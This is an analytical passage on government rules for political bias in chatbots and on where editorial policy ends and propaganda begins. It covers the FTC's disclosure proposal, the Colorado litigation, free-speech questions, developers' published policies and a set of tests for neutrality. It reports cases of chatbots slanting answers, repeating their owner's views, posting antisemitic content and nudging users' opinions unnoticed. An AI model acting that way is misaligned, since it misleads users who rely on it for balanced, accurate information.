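The Pentagon issued its own contract templates in a memo dated October 20, 2026. They give a contractor 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an answer that appears to break the rules, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. Before sending a notice, officials have to judge that the answer isn't neutral. Companies had already objected to a similar clause from the General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for other agencies. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that criticized the revised version, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed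 industry concerns, comments show*.

### The FTC's proposal

Trump signed another order, Executive Order 14365, the same day the budget office issued its memorandum. The order directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to explain how that law applies when states require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models".

The FTC released its answer, the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on July 1, 2026, after a 2-0 vote. The Federal Register published it on July 7 as a proposal with no effective date, and public comments closed on July 31. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* later reported that the agency hadn't said when it might adopt a final version. In late September, the consumer protection lawyer DiResta still called the statement "proposed" in *The Federal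 Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*.

The proposal relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. As Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, explains, the FTC must show that a company made a misleading claim or omission that was material, meaning important to customers' decisions, and likely to mislead reasonable people. It doesn't have to find a customer who was actually misled. The FTC applies this rule to chatbots as follows:

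1. AI companies have told the public for years that their systems try to give the best possible answers, so customers reasonably expect the systems to aim for truth and accuracy.
2. A company can steer a system toward another goal, such as promoting an ideology, avoiding controversy or reducing its legal risk.
3. Customers have no reason to suspect this, so steering can deceive them if the company doesn't disclose it.
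4. The company's motive is irrelevant. Obeying a state law is no defense, because the customer is just as badly misled.
5. The company can avoid deceiving anyone by making clear that its system puts some other goal first.

Under the FTC's high standard for disclosure, a sentence in the terms of service is not enough, and a single notice that is later moved to fine print probably isn't either. According to the National Law Review (2026), a company would have to correct, in plain view, customers' belief that its system always tries to give them the best answer. The more surprising the company's goal, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure must be. Gab openly describes Arya as a Christian and conservative chatbot, but it might still have to repeat this where people type their questions.

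Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the FTC's examples also include a company that has its chatbot avoid politically sensitive topics without telling users. A school could still tell its homework chatbot not to discuss abortion if it told pupils about the restriction.

The proposal covers only deliberate changes, so it applies to mandated and favored viewpoints but not to absorbed ones. This makes it hard to enforce. PYMNTS notes that chatbots give different answers to the same question, and that the FTC has no test for separating an honest mistake from deliberate steering. A survey showing that a chatbot leans left wouldn't prove that the slant was deliberate.

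### Why the FTC objects to Colorado's law

The FTC's main example of a law that could push companies into deception is an act Colorado passed in 2024. It required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", defined as unlawful treatment or impact that disfavors people because of characteristics such as race, sex or age. High-risk systems were those that played a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, education and health care.

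xAI sued Colorado on April 9, 2026. It argued that the act would force it to redesign or retrain Grok to fit the state's view of fairness, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). In other words, xAI accused Colorado of demanding a mandated viewpoint. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side and claimed that the act itself required discrimination. It pointed out that the definition exempted the use of AI to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

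On May 14, before the act took effect, Colorado replaced it with a new one that applies from January 1, 2027 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). The FTC's text refers to the "recently revised" act, which Spencer Fane identifies as the replacement, although some news coverage gave the impression that the FTC was attacking a law that no longer existed.

The FTC argues that Colorado can hold a developer liable for discriminatory results when a customer uses its product, which gives the developer a reason to change the product's answers. Suppose a bank asks a model which applicants are likely to repay a loan, and accurate predictions would lead it to approve fewer people from one ethnic group. To avoid liability, the developer might adjust the predictions until the groups had equal results. The bank would then unknowingly rely on worse predictions. The FTC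 says federal law overrides a state law that requires such changes where the two conflict.

The National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers, replies in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that the FTC wrongly treats any correction of bias as a loss of accuracy. Suppose a model has learned to rank job applicants from the past decisions of managers who undervalued women. Correcting its rankings would make it better at finding people who can do the job. A correction can improve or worsen a prediction, depending on what was wrong with the original, so the FTC can't establish in advance that Colorado's law requires distortion.

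Neither example has much to do with how chatbots answer political questions. A law about loans and hiring might make a developer more cautious about what its chatbot says on race, as xAI claims, but nobody has yet shown that this has happened.

### The case for a disclosure rule

Supporters of the FTC's proposal can point out that it doesn't forbid any opinion. A company may build a socialist or nationalist chatbot if it tells customers what they are getting. If it promises neutrality but secretly instructs the chatbot to favor liberal or conservative views, it is lying about its product. Users can't easily protect themselves, since most participants in the experiments with slanted writing assistants didn't notice the slant.

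The FTC later applied similar reasoning to an issue that doesn't involve ideology, when it proposed a statement on stores that secretly set prices based on a customer's income or browsing history. Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *FTC Targets Undisclosed Personalized Pricing Practices* (2026) explains that stores could keep setting prices this way if they disclosed it. This is some evidence that the agency didn't invent its theory just to attack liberal chatbots.

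Even some of the FTC's critics share its worry about state laws. R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”* (2026) cites a count of more than 1,800 pending AI-related bills, most of them in the states. R Street, a think tank that generally favors lighter regulation, argues that companies can't build 50 versions of a chatbot, so the strictest large state may end up setting the rules for everyone. This is a good reason to want one national policy, but a bad one would do more harm than a bad state law, because an American company can sometimes leave a state but can hardly avoid the federal government.

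### Who would judge accuracy?

R Street nevertheless opposes the proposal as "algorithmic speech policing". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) raises a similar objection in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, where Noble and Tsukayama (2026) write that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth".

In their joint comment, EFF and its two allies imagine the same policy applied to newspapers. A federal agency would declare that newspapers claim to report the truth and that readers rely on this claim. Any newspaper that secretly put an ideology first would then have to change its editorial practices or carry a permanent disclaimer, and the agency would decide whether the disclaimer was adequate. The groups say no one would accept this as ordinary consumer protection.

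A supporter could answer that people know newspapers have editors and political leanings, whereas many think of a chatbot as more like a calculator. That may be true, but the FTC would need evidence that people think this way. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026), complains that the agency has none. This is slightly overstated, because the FTC does quote AI companies' advertising, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) notes. But an advertisement promising reliable answers is weak evidence of what customers expect to hear when they ask whether abortion is wrong.

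Another objection is that no unsteered chatbot exists for comparison. The three groups point out that developers cannot complete post-training without judging how the model should behave. An individual fact in an answer can be accurate or inaccurate, but the groups think it makes no sense to call a model's overall behavior accurate. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) likewise argues that the FTC misunderstands how developers build these systems.

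This is a serious problem for the idea that steering always moves a chatbot away from the truth, since Anthropic steers Claude toward balance and would presumably say this makes its answers better. It is a smaller problem if the FTC only pursues specific lies. If a company says it gives its chatbot no instructions about a candidate but does, its claim is false no matter how a neutral chatbot would have answered. The three groups accept that the FTC can act against false statements that cause commercial harm. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* also finds that the FTC's legal analysis concerns what companies say about their models, while the surrounding language reads like a threat to sue over liberal answers.

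That language is the critics' best evidence of a political purpose. The FTC imagines one developer who trains a model to correct "historical injustices" in the facts, and another who pursues "so-called 'equity'". The three groups conclude that the FTC has taken a side in a political debate. They say a future commission could use the same power to attack a chatbot's answers on climate science or vaccines, which they would also oppose. Masnick cites a former FTC lawyer's sarcastic request for a quarterly "schedule of values", so that companies would know which ideologies to support.

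Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) recounts how such ambitions got the FTC into trouble in 1978, when it proposed limiting television advertisements for sugary foods on children's programs. The Washington Post's editorial board mocked the agency as "a great national nanny", and Congress then cut back its powers.

The proposal could affect chatbots even if the FTC never brings a case. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) says a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance. But the three groups fear "jawboning", in which officials threaten trouble to get what they couldn't lawfully order. A developer worried about an investigation might quietly make its chatbot more conservative. That would give users a chatbot with an undisclosed political goal, which is what the FTC says it wants to prevent.

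There was little sign of such an effect by June 2026. In the Washington Post's test that month, 11 months after the procurement order, most of ChatGPT's answers still leaned left. But the test came just before the FTC's proposal, and it used the public version of ChatGPT rather than anything the government had bought.

### Chatbots and the First Amendment

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from the government, not from private companies. OpenAI can therefore favor a viewpoint without violating the amendment, but a law ordering OpenAI to favor the same viewpoint would probably violate it.

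The most relevant recent ruling is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about state laws that restricted how social media companies could remove or rank posts. The Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts, much as a newspaper does, and that it is not the government's job to decide "the right balance of private expression". The Court sent the cases back to lower courts without finally deciding whether the laws were valid, but its statement about balance poses a difficulty for any agency that wants to make chatbots less biased.

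The government has more freedom as a customer. A senator can hire a speechwriter who shares her politics, and an agency can choose a chatbot whose answers it is willing to give in its own name. The three groups concede that the procurement order "may well be permissible" for this reason. They object when the government tries to apply the same preferences to chatbots that other people use.

This boundary may be hard to maintain in practice. A developer could sell agencies a special version with its own system prompt, which would affect nobody else. But if the developer found it cheaper to retrain its main model, the government's preferences would reach millions of people who never agreed to them. A contract that dictated what the company told its other customers would be much harder to defend as ordinary purchasing.

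Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers count as speech. The three groups argue that they do, because courts have protected computer code, interactive video games, and search results. In *Zhang v. Baidu.com* (2014), one of their examples, activists sued a Chinese search engine for leaving out their writing about democracy in China. A federal court in New York dismissed the case, treating the search engine's selection of results as protected editorial judgment. American law can therefore protect a company that hides what the Chinese government wants hidden, at least when the court treats the choices as the company's own.

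The case against protection is that a developer doesn't select or even see each answer. The platforms in *Moody* were applying their own rules to posts that people had written, whereas no person has written a chatbot's reply. The three groups respond that people have a right to receive information, whatever its source, so a restriction on chatbots could violate users' rights even if neither the chatbot nor its developer was speaking.

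The developer's own claim to constitutional protection is strongest for answers it has steered, because it deliberately chose what to express. The FTC's proposal concerns those same answers. The agency's best response is that it would be regulating the promise a company makes about its product, not the answer itself, and the Constitution gives little protection to false advertising.

Recent lawsuits have not settled the question. In the Colorado case, xAI and the state's attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement on April 27, before the court had ruled on the speech claim, according to National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). xAI also challenged a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make realistic nude images of real people. A judge refused to block that law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and hadn't shown it would suffer irreparable harm. xAI has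 appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026).

### Washington and Beijing

| | China's rules for chatbots | US procurement rules | FTC proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Services for the public in mainland China | Language models that federal agencies buy | Companies that market AI systems |
| Penalties | Warnings, orders to make corrections, suspension of the service, and penalties under other laws | Loss of the contract | An FTC case under the existing law on deception |
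| Prior approval | A security assessment for services that could shape public opinion | Documents for the agency that is buying, but no license to operate | None |
| Courts | Can't strike down a rule for violating free speech | Companies can challenge the rules as unconstitutional | Companies can make the same challenge, and the FTC must prove deception |
| What the rule prescribes | Protection for the socialist system, national unity and the national image | Truthfulness and neutrality, with a list of disfavored ideas | Disclosure of any goal that comes before accuracy |

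One view is that the Chinese and American rules differ in kind. China protects particular conclusions, including conclusions about the people who make the rules, and even a true statement can break its ban on harming the national image. The American rules instead prescribe a procedure for finding out the truth, presenting it neutrally and disclosing any other goal. A chatbot that accurately reports a failure of the Trump administration complies with them. An American company can also give up the contract, publish a disclaimer or sue, options that a Chinese company lacks. A company in China could not offer the public a chatbot that called for an end to one-party rule, even with a disclaimer.

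The opposing view is that the American and Chinese rules differ only in degree. Both governments start with values that few people reject, such as truth in the United States and democracy and harmony in China, and then have officials decide what those values require. Both say they are protecting the public from falsehood, and China's rules also ban "false and harmful" information. Both cover the same parts of a chatbot, including its training, instructions and filters. Both may also work mostly by leading companies to avoid anything an official might dislike. On this view, Americans are protected by independent courts, elections and a free press rather than by the wording of the rules, and would lose much of that protection if those institutions weakened.

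The first view is more convincing about the rules as written. Accuracy is a defense in the United States but not in China, and under the FTC's proposal, disclosing a bias would be a defense too. These differences are substantial, but the list of disfavored ideas doesn't fit the description of a neutral procedure, because an official can use it to object to a conclusion without showing that it is false.

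Suppose someone asks a federal agency's chatbot about the death penalty, and it gives only the arguments against. An official complains, and the developer adds the arguments in favor. The government has changed the answer but has not mandated a viewpoint, because the chatbot now takes no position.

Suppose someone asks the same chatbot why Black families in America have less wealth on average than white families. Its answer includes well-supported evidence that past discrimination kept many Black families from buying homes. An official notifies the developer that the answer promotes the idea of systemic racism, and the developer has 15 business days to reply. If the developer sends the evidence and the official withdraws the complaint, the truth-seeking principle has protected the answer. If the developer deletes the evidence from the answer to keep its contract, the neutrality rule has given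 the chatbot a mandated viewpoint that the government prefers.

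## Where does editorial policy end and propaganda begin?

A newspaper can back the same party for a hundred years without most people calling it propaganda. Its owner chooses an editor, the editor takes positions on taxes or immigration, and readers who dislike them buy another paper. A developer that gives its chatbot a political viewpoint could say it is doing the same thing. The comparison works if chatbots share the features that make the newspaper's behavior acceptable.

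### What newspapers have that chatbots lack

Readers usually know who owns a newspaper, and they learn its politics from its endorsements and columnists. Many newspapers print news and opinion on different pages, so readers can follow the news without reading the editorials. Rivals also have a commercial reason to expose a newspaper's mistakes. These safeguards often fail, for example when an owner pressures reporters to drop a story, but together they help readers allow for a newspaper's bias and check its claims elsewhere.

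Chatbot users know which company they are dealing with, but seldom know which political positions it has chosen. A chatbot has no separate opinion page, and it mixes facts and judgments in the same paragraph, in the same even tone. Its answers are also private, which makes faults harder for critics to identify. After the BBC edited a speech by Donald Trump, its chairman acknowledged that the edit "did give the impression of a direct call for violent action", according to the online magazine Seen & Unseen. Critics could point to the fault because all the viewers had seen the same program. If a chatbot summarizes the speech just as badly for one person, nobody else sees the summary, and the next person may get a fair one.

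A single system can also serve hundreds of millions of people, according to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* warns that nudging so many people toward one set of views could have "an outsized effect on society". However, chatbots have one advantage over newspapers in that a doubtful reader can question them and ask for the other side.

A chatbot may be more like a public broadcaster than a newspaper. Lord Reith, the BBC's founding director-general, wanted it to conduct a single national conversation, according to The New World. People hold the BBC to a stricter standard than a party newspaper because it promises to be fair to everyone. By the same reasoning, ChatGPT should meet a broadcaster's standard because OpenAI promises objectivity, while Gab's openly conservative Arya need only meet a party newspaper's.

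### The developers' rulebooks

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have each published rules for how their chatbots should handle politics. These rules are editorial policies in the ordinary sense because, like a newspaper's style guide, they set out a publisher's standing choices.

When OpenAI introduced the February 2025 edition of its Model Spec, it said its models should help people make their own decisions, which included "avoiding steering users with an agenda". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists that edition's rules, under which models should be objective and present "perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". OpenAI also wrote that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda", according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*.

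Objectivity is a default that users can override only with an explicit instruction. In March 2026, OpenAI explained that such defaults shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes". Someone who asks for a socialist analysis of rent control should therefore get one, but someone who only sounds like a socialist should get the same balanced answer as everyone else. OpenAI also pledged never to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages in ChatGPT. This pledge covers only one of the five places where a viewpoint can enter, though OpenAI says it trains its models toward the same published principles.

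An exception in the October 2025 edition could allow mandated viewpoints. OpenAI says that adapting a model to a particular country should never override principles such as objectivity, "except as it relates to legal compliance". It also promises to be open about significant changes made because of local laws. If a government required a particular answer about a border dispute, OpenAI could follow its own rules by complying and disclosing the change. The company has since updated the document, for instance by adding principles for teenagers in December 2025 (OpenAI, *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025).

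Anthropic wants Claude to be fair, and to be seen as fair, by people across the political spectrum. Claude should generally avoid "unsolicited political opinions", as most professionals who deal with the public do. It should use neutral terms where possible, and "provide the best case for most viewpoints if asked to do so". On questions without "empirical or moral consensus", it should represent several perspectives. Anthropic also tells Claude not to create false impressions through "selective emphasis" or "misleading implicature". An account of the Tiananmen Square killings that misled by omission would therefore break Anthropic's rules even if every sentence in it were true.

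Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lets operators turn off balanced perspectives, for example to give students one-sided arguments for debate practice, but it doesn't let them have Claude give users false information that could deceive them. A campaign could still argue that its one-sided chatbot made only true statements, and a user who didn't know the chatbot had been told to take one side could mistake it for a neutral source.

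xAI has published Grok's actual system prompts rather than a long statement of principles. In May 2025 they told Grok to stick to its "core beliefs of truth-seeking and neutrality" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", according to a Verge report reposted by techyes. In July, xAI added an instruction to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", as PolitiFact reported. After users caught Grok looking up Musk's opinions, xAI told it not to form preferences automatically from his public statements, according to The Decoder (2025).

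A company's prompts are better evidence of what it has told its chatbot than its principles are, but only if it publishes all of them. Willison noticed that one of the lines xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts was missing from xAI's published prompt history. He suggested that xAI publish new prompts automatically instead of by hand.

These documents are useful mainly because critics can hold companies to them. Anthropic says publishing its constitution lets people tell which of Claude's behaviors are "intended versus unintended". If ChatGPT gives only left-leaning arguments on a question about values, anyone can point out that this departs from OpenAI's own rules. But publishing rules doesn't guarantee that a chatbot follows them, as OpenAI acknowledges.

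### Is neutrality possible?

All three companies promise some form of neutrality or balance without defining it precisely. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias "in any direction" but has never defined bias, according to aggregoctt's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, a reposted press report. OpenAI's test measures five faults, which show what the company wants to prevent but not where it thinks the political middle is.

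Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no chatbot can be completely neutral. By neutrality they mean not favoring some political viewpoints over others, and they give four reasons why this is impossible even in theory:

- Neutrality depends on values of its own, such as tolerance and civility.
- The middle of the political spectrum is itself a political position.
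- Taking no position helps whichever side is already stronger.
- Nobody can fully verify neutrality, because the effects of an answer are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden.

They add that biased training data and human choices affect every model, and that a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer.

These are good arguments against a company that claims perfect neutrality, but they don't make every departure from neutrality equally serious. No football referee is perfectly impartial, yet a referee who takes a bribe is much worse than one who is slightly influenced by the home crowd. Fisher and colleagues accept this, quoting the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Their point about hidden intentions also matters less when a published or leaked instruction reveals its purpose.

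The BBC has faced the same difficulty. According to The New World, a 2007 report by Richard Tait and John Bridcut called impartiality "an elusive, almost magical substance" and compared it to a mixture of twelve ingredients, including accuracy, balance, fairness and transparency. These ingredients can conflict, since balancing the answer to a factual question can make it less accurate.

Fisher and colleagues therefore propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, each with its own costs.

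| Technique | What it involves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The chatbot declines to answer | Users don't get information they may need |
| Avoidance | The chatbot gives related facts without answering | Users may be confused, and the choice of facts can hint at a position |
| Reasonable pluralism | The chatbot presents all reasonable views | Someone must decide what is reasonable, and weak views may look as strong as good ones |
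| Output transparency | The chatbot labels a biased answer as biased | The answer can still influence people |
| Uniform neutrality | The chatbot responds consistently across users and political subjects | Its answers can't fit individual needs, and may be consistently slanted |
| Reflective neutrality | The chatbot mirrors each user's own leaning | It can reinforce what people already believe |
| System transparency | The developer documents the chatbot's leanings | The leanings remain |
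| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among chatbots with different biases | Users have to know what those biases are |

They also express these techniques as formulas. Uniform neutrality is *M*(*x*|*K*) ≈ *M*(*x*|*L*), meaning that model *M* gives roughly the same answer to question *x* whether the accompanying information is *K* or *L*, such as a user's location in a liberal or a conservative state. Neutrality through diversity is Var({*M*ᵢ(*x*)}) > *k*, meaning that different chatbots' answers to the same question vary by more than a threshold *k*. Neither formula requires answers to be true, so a chatbot could satisfy the first by telling everyone the same lie, and a group of chatbots could satisfy the second by telling different lies.

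Reflective neutrality is the hardest of the eight to accept as neutral. A chatbot that agreed with every user wouldn't favor one party overall, but OpenAI counts amplifying a user's political views as bias.

Fisher and colleagues also tested which techniques chatbots were using. They turned 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into opinion questions, which they thought models should answer directly. GPT-4o did so 64.6 percent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered several viewpoints in 68.8 percent of its answers and avoided the question in 16.7 percent. On ordinary political questions, the researchers wanted models to offer several viewpoints. GPT-4o did so 99.3 percent of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without labeling it in about a fifth of its answers. All of these models are old. GPT-4o also classified the answers, and people who checked small samples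 agreed with its classifications only 75 percent of the time.

The researchers had to decide for themselves that human rights needed no balancing and other political questions did. Most people in democracies would probably agree, but a government that rejects some of those rights could call direct answers about them biased. Even approximate neutrality therefore involves editorial choices.

Fisher and colleagues suggest a "Political Nutrition Label" for each chatbot to make those choices visible. It would describe the chatbot's leanings, for example on economic and social questions, and possible sources of bias, such as its training data and the people who evaluated it. They recommend separate labels for different countries and languages. They leave open who should decide what the label includes. If a government decided, it would face the same complaint as the FTC, that officials were judging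 political speech.

### Six tests

Since neutrality is a matter of degree, no single rule is likely to separate editorial policy from propaganda. Six questions can help, although each has counterexamples:

1. Does the developer disclose the chatbot's stance?
2. Will the chatbot give the best opposing case when someone asks for it?
3. Does the chatbot treat the sides equally when they swap places?
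4. Was the developer free to decide otherwise?
5. Can users reach rival sources?
6. Does the rule behind the answer aim at accuracy or at a fixed conclusion?

Disclosure lets users take the source's motives into account. Anthropic gives Claude a similar rule of thumb about manipulation, that it is a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it "wouldn't feel comfortable sharing". The rule also works for developers, because a company that would be embarrassed to publish an instruction probably expects its users to object to it.

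But disclosure alone can't turn propaganda into editorial policy. The *People's Daily* is openly the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, and *Der Stürmer* was openly antisemitic. Ross's conditions for propaganda don't require a hidden source, and an atrocity story invented by a party newspaper is still false when the party's name is printed above it. Disclosure may not protect readers much either, since in earlier experiments people who noticed a chatbot's slant changed their views about as much as people who didn't. Failing to disclose a stance can also be harmless, as when a developer doesn't announce that its chatbot opposes slavery.

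A chatbot that will argue the other side gives users a quick way to correct a one-sided answer. Anthropic promises this only for "most viewpoints", which leaves room to refuse, say, a persuasive case for genocide. Such a refusal is poor evidence of propaganda. But a chatbot that argues the other side when asked can still mislead most of its users. If the wartime ministry from Walton's example left a defeat out of every bulletin but honestly answered anyone who wrote to ask about it, only listeners who already suspected something would write.

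Giving a chatbot the same request about each side can reveal a double standard that isn't visible in a single answer. If it refuses to write a flyer against Xi Jinping but writes one against Trump, the refusal doesn't look like a general policy. Anthropic's even-handedness test works this way, and the company has released it so that other developers can use it. But equal treatment can mislead when one side has better evidence. According to Duck of Minerva's *Can the news ever be impartial?*, the BBC created "a false equivalence between the two positions" in covering the economic case for Brexit.

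The result also depends on which sides the tester compares. A question about the Democrats' health plan pairs naturally with one about the Republicans' plan, but it is unclear what to pair with a question about the detention of Uyghurs. If both major parties support a war, a chatbot can treat them identically and never mention the war's opponents.

An editorial policy is a publisher's own choice, so it matters whether the developer was free to choose differently. Chinese companies have to protect the government's positions, whereas OpenAI can change its political rules whenever it wants. OpenAI removed a reference to "politically unbiased" models from a policy document and said it was only trying to "streamline" the text, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model*.

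The BBC also shows that a state requirement can make journalism less like propaganda. Its Royal Charter legally requires it to be impartial, which it interprets as a duty to aim for balance, fairness and due weight, according to Seen & Unseen. This prevents it from choosing to support the Conservative Party, for example. What the state requires therefore matters. Being free to choose a message doesn't guarantee honesty either, since the tobacco companies chose to run their misleading campaigns.

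A developer's freedom to set its own editorial policy is also a matter of degree. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* interprets Anthropic's even-handedness training as an effort to align Claude with current US political demands. That training began before Trump returned to office, so his administration can at most explain why the company later publicized it.

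Rival sources make it harder for any one publisher to control what people believe. Fisher and colleagues trace this idea to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who argued in 1919 that the best ideas win through competition. OpenAI likewise gives other companies wide freedom to restrict the chatbots they build on its models, trusting that overly restrictive ones will do worse in an open market. But users won't switch to a rival if they don't notice a slant, and rivals may share it. Fisher and colleagues say that most current models have a liberal bias, so the variety they hope for doesn't yet exist.

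Access to rival sources doesn't settle whether a publication is propaganda. A small town's only newspaper isn't propaganda just because it has no competitors, and *Der Stürmer* was propaganda even though Germans in the 1920s could buy many other newspapers.

Finally, a rule can set a method for finding the truth, or it can settle the answer in advance. Requiring editors to confirm casualty figures with two sources may produce good or bad news, but forbidding them to report a defeat gives the public a false picture whenever the army loses. According to VentureBeat, Grok 3 was once instructed to avoid sources that mentioned Musk or Trump as significant spreaders of misinformation. That instruction settled the answer in advance, because it applied however good the evidence in those sources was.

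A company's claim to be pursuing accuracy doesn't show that it is doing so. Musk says that Grok is committed to "political neutrality" and being "maximally truth-seeking". According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the New York Times tested Grok on 41 political questions with system prompts that xAI had used at different times, and found that xAI had repeatedly changed Grok to favor conservative positions, sometimes in response to Musk's complaints. This method is better than comparing successive products because it tests the effect of the instructions. It can't test instructions that xAI never published, though, and a move to the right doesn't by itself show that the answers became less accurate.

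The distinction between accuracy and a fixed conclusion is less useful for questions about values. Frederick Douglass published an antislavery newspaper. Presumably no evidence would have persuaded him to support slavery, but he could still report the facts accurately.

### The tests and the stock cases

The table applies the six tests to the five stock cases. The verdicts are this reference's own analysis. "Pass" means the case resembles acceptable editorial policy on that test, and "fail" means it doesn't.

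| Test | Official line required by law | Refusal or omission required by law | State media claims from training data | Position ordered by the owner | Lean nobody chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Fail, unless the chatbot mentions the law | Pass for an open refusal, fail for a hidden omission | Fail, unless the chatbot names the source | Depends on whether the owner admits it | Fail until the developer publishes the lean |
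| Opposing case on request | Usually fail | Usually fail | Probably pass | Depends on the order | Probably pass |
| Equal treatment | Fail | Fail | Probably fail on those subjects | Probably fail | Depends on the lean and the request |
| Freedom to decide otherwise | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Rival sources | Depends on the country | Depends on the country | Depends on what rivals learned from | Pass in an open market | Depends on whether rivals lean the same way |
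| Accuracy or fixed conclusion | Usually fail | Usually fail | No developer's rule to judge | Fail | No rule to judge |

An official position required by law can be true. Germany forbids Holocaust denial, so a chatbot there that says the Holocaust happened is taking a position its developer couldn't lawfully reverse. The answer fails the test of freedom and offers no opposing case, but it is accurate and supported by overwhelming evidence. A legally required denial that there is evidence of detention camps fails the same tests and is also misleading, so the tests can't replace examining the answer itself.

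A legally required refusal may also have nothing to do with a political conclusion. If a court forbids the press to name a crime victim, a chatbot that openly withholds the name is protecting a person rather than a government. A ban on discussing a massacre, by contrast, protects the official account. This is why the table has "usually fail" for refusals and omissions on the question of accuracy.

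When a chatbot repeats state media claims that it learned in training, its developer has no rule requiring those claims, but the officials who scripted the original articles probably did. As with the planted newspaper story, whether the output counts as propaganda depends on whether one is judging the developer or the officials.

An owner's order passes the test of freedom because the owner chose it, even though the employees who carried it out may have had little choice. A newspaper's endorsement of a candidate is a fixed conclusion, like the one marked "fail" in the last row, but the newspaper prints it as opinion, and readers know it is meant to persuade them. A chatbot that gave the same endorsement in reply to a factual question about the candidates would remove this protection. It would be much closer to the newspaper if it labeled the endorsement as its owner's opinion and described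 the candidates accurately.

A chatbot with an unintended political lean can treat parties equally in some tasks but not in others. For example, it can write equally good essays for both parties but still give one-sided short answers.

Owners in open markets will nearly always pass the tests for freedom and rivals, but passing both can't make up for a deliberate lie about a massacre, so the results don't add up to a score.

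### Would everyone be a propagandist?

One objection is that nearly all political speech fails at least one test, so if failing one were enough to make someone a propagandist, the word would cover almost everyone. A leaflet for a higher minimum wage has a fixed conclusion and probably leaves out the employers' best arguments. A priest can choose the words of his sermon, but he can't deny the existence of God and keep his job.

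But failing a test shows only that something differs from a certain kind of editorial policy. It might be advocacy, advertising, censorship or an honest mistake. To count as propaganda, it must still meet the conditions of a definition, such as the epistemic defect and intention to persuade that Ross requires. The leaflet's readers know that it comes from a campaign, whereas people who ask a chatbot about the minimum wage may expect to hear both sides, especially if the developer has promised balance.

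The objection still has some force, because the tests include no threshold for how serious a failure must be. Two careful people could agree on every cell of the table and still disagree about whether a moderately slanted chatbot counts as propaganda.

### Do the tests excuse Western companies?

The opposite complaint is that the tests were designed for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic to pass. These companies publish their rules, can usually change them without a government's permission, and have competitors that users can switch to. A Chinese developer has less freedom, however honest its engineers are. Meanwhile, a few American executives can influence the political answers that chatbots give to hundreds of millions of people who never elected them.

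This is partly right. Freedom and competition are features of the country where a company works, so meeting those conditions doesn't show that the company behaves well. Freedom can increase a company's responsibility, because if it chose to mislead its users, it can't blame the law.

Western companies have less of an advantage on the other tests. xAI was free to tell Grok 3 to avoid sources critical of Musk and Trump, but the instruction still protected a fixed conclusion. Claude's unequal treatment of flyers about different governments counts against it even though Anthropic publishes a long constitution. A Chinese model can also do well, as GLM did when it answered the question about human rights in China by describing the evidence.

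Critics can also apply the swap test to themselves. If a Chinese company had told its chatbot to avoid sources that called Xi Jinping a spreader of misinformation, many Americans would have called the instruction propaganda without asking whether an official had ordered it. Anyone who would do that should either judge the instruction about Musk and Trump by the same standard or explain why a government's power makes the Chinese case worse.
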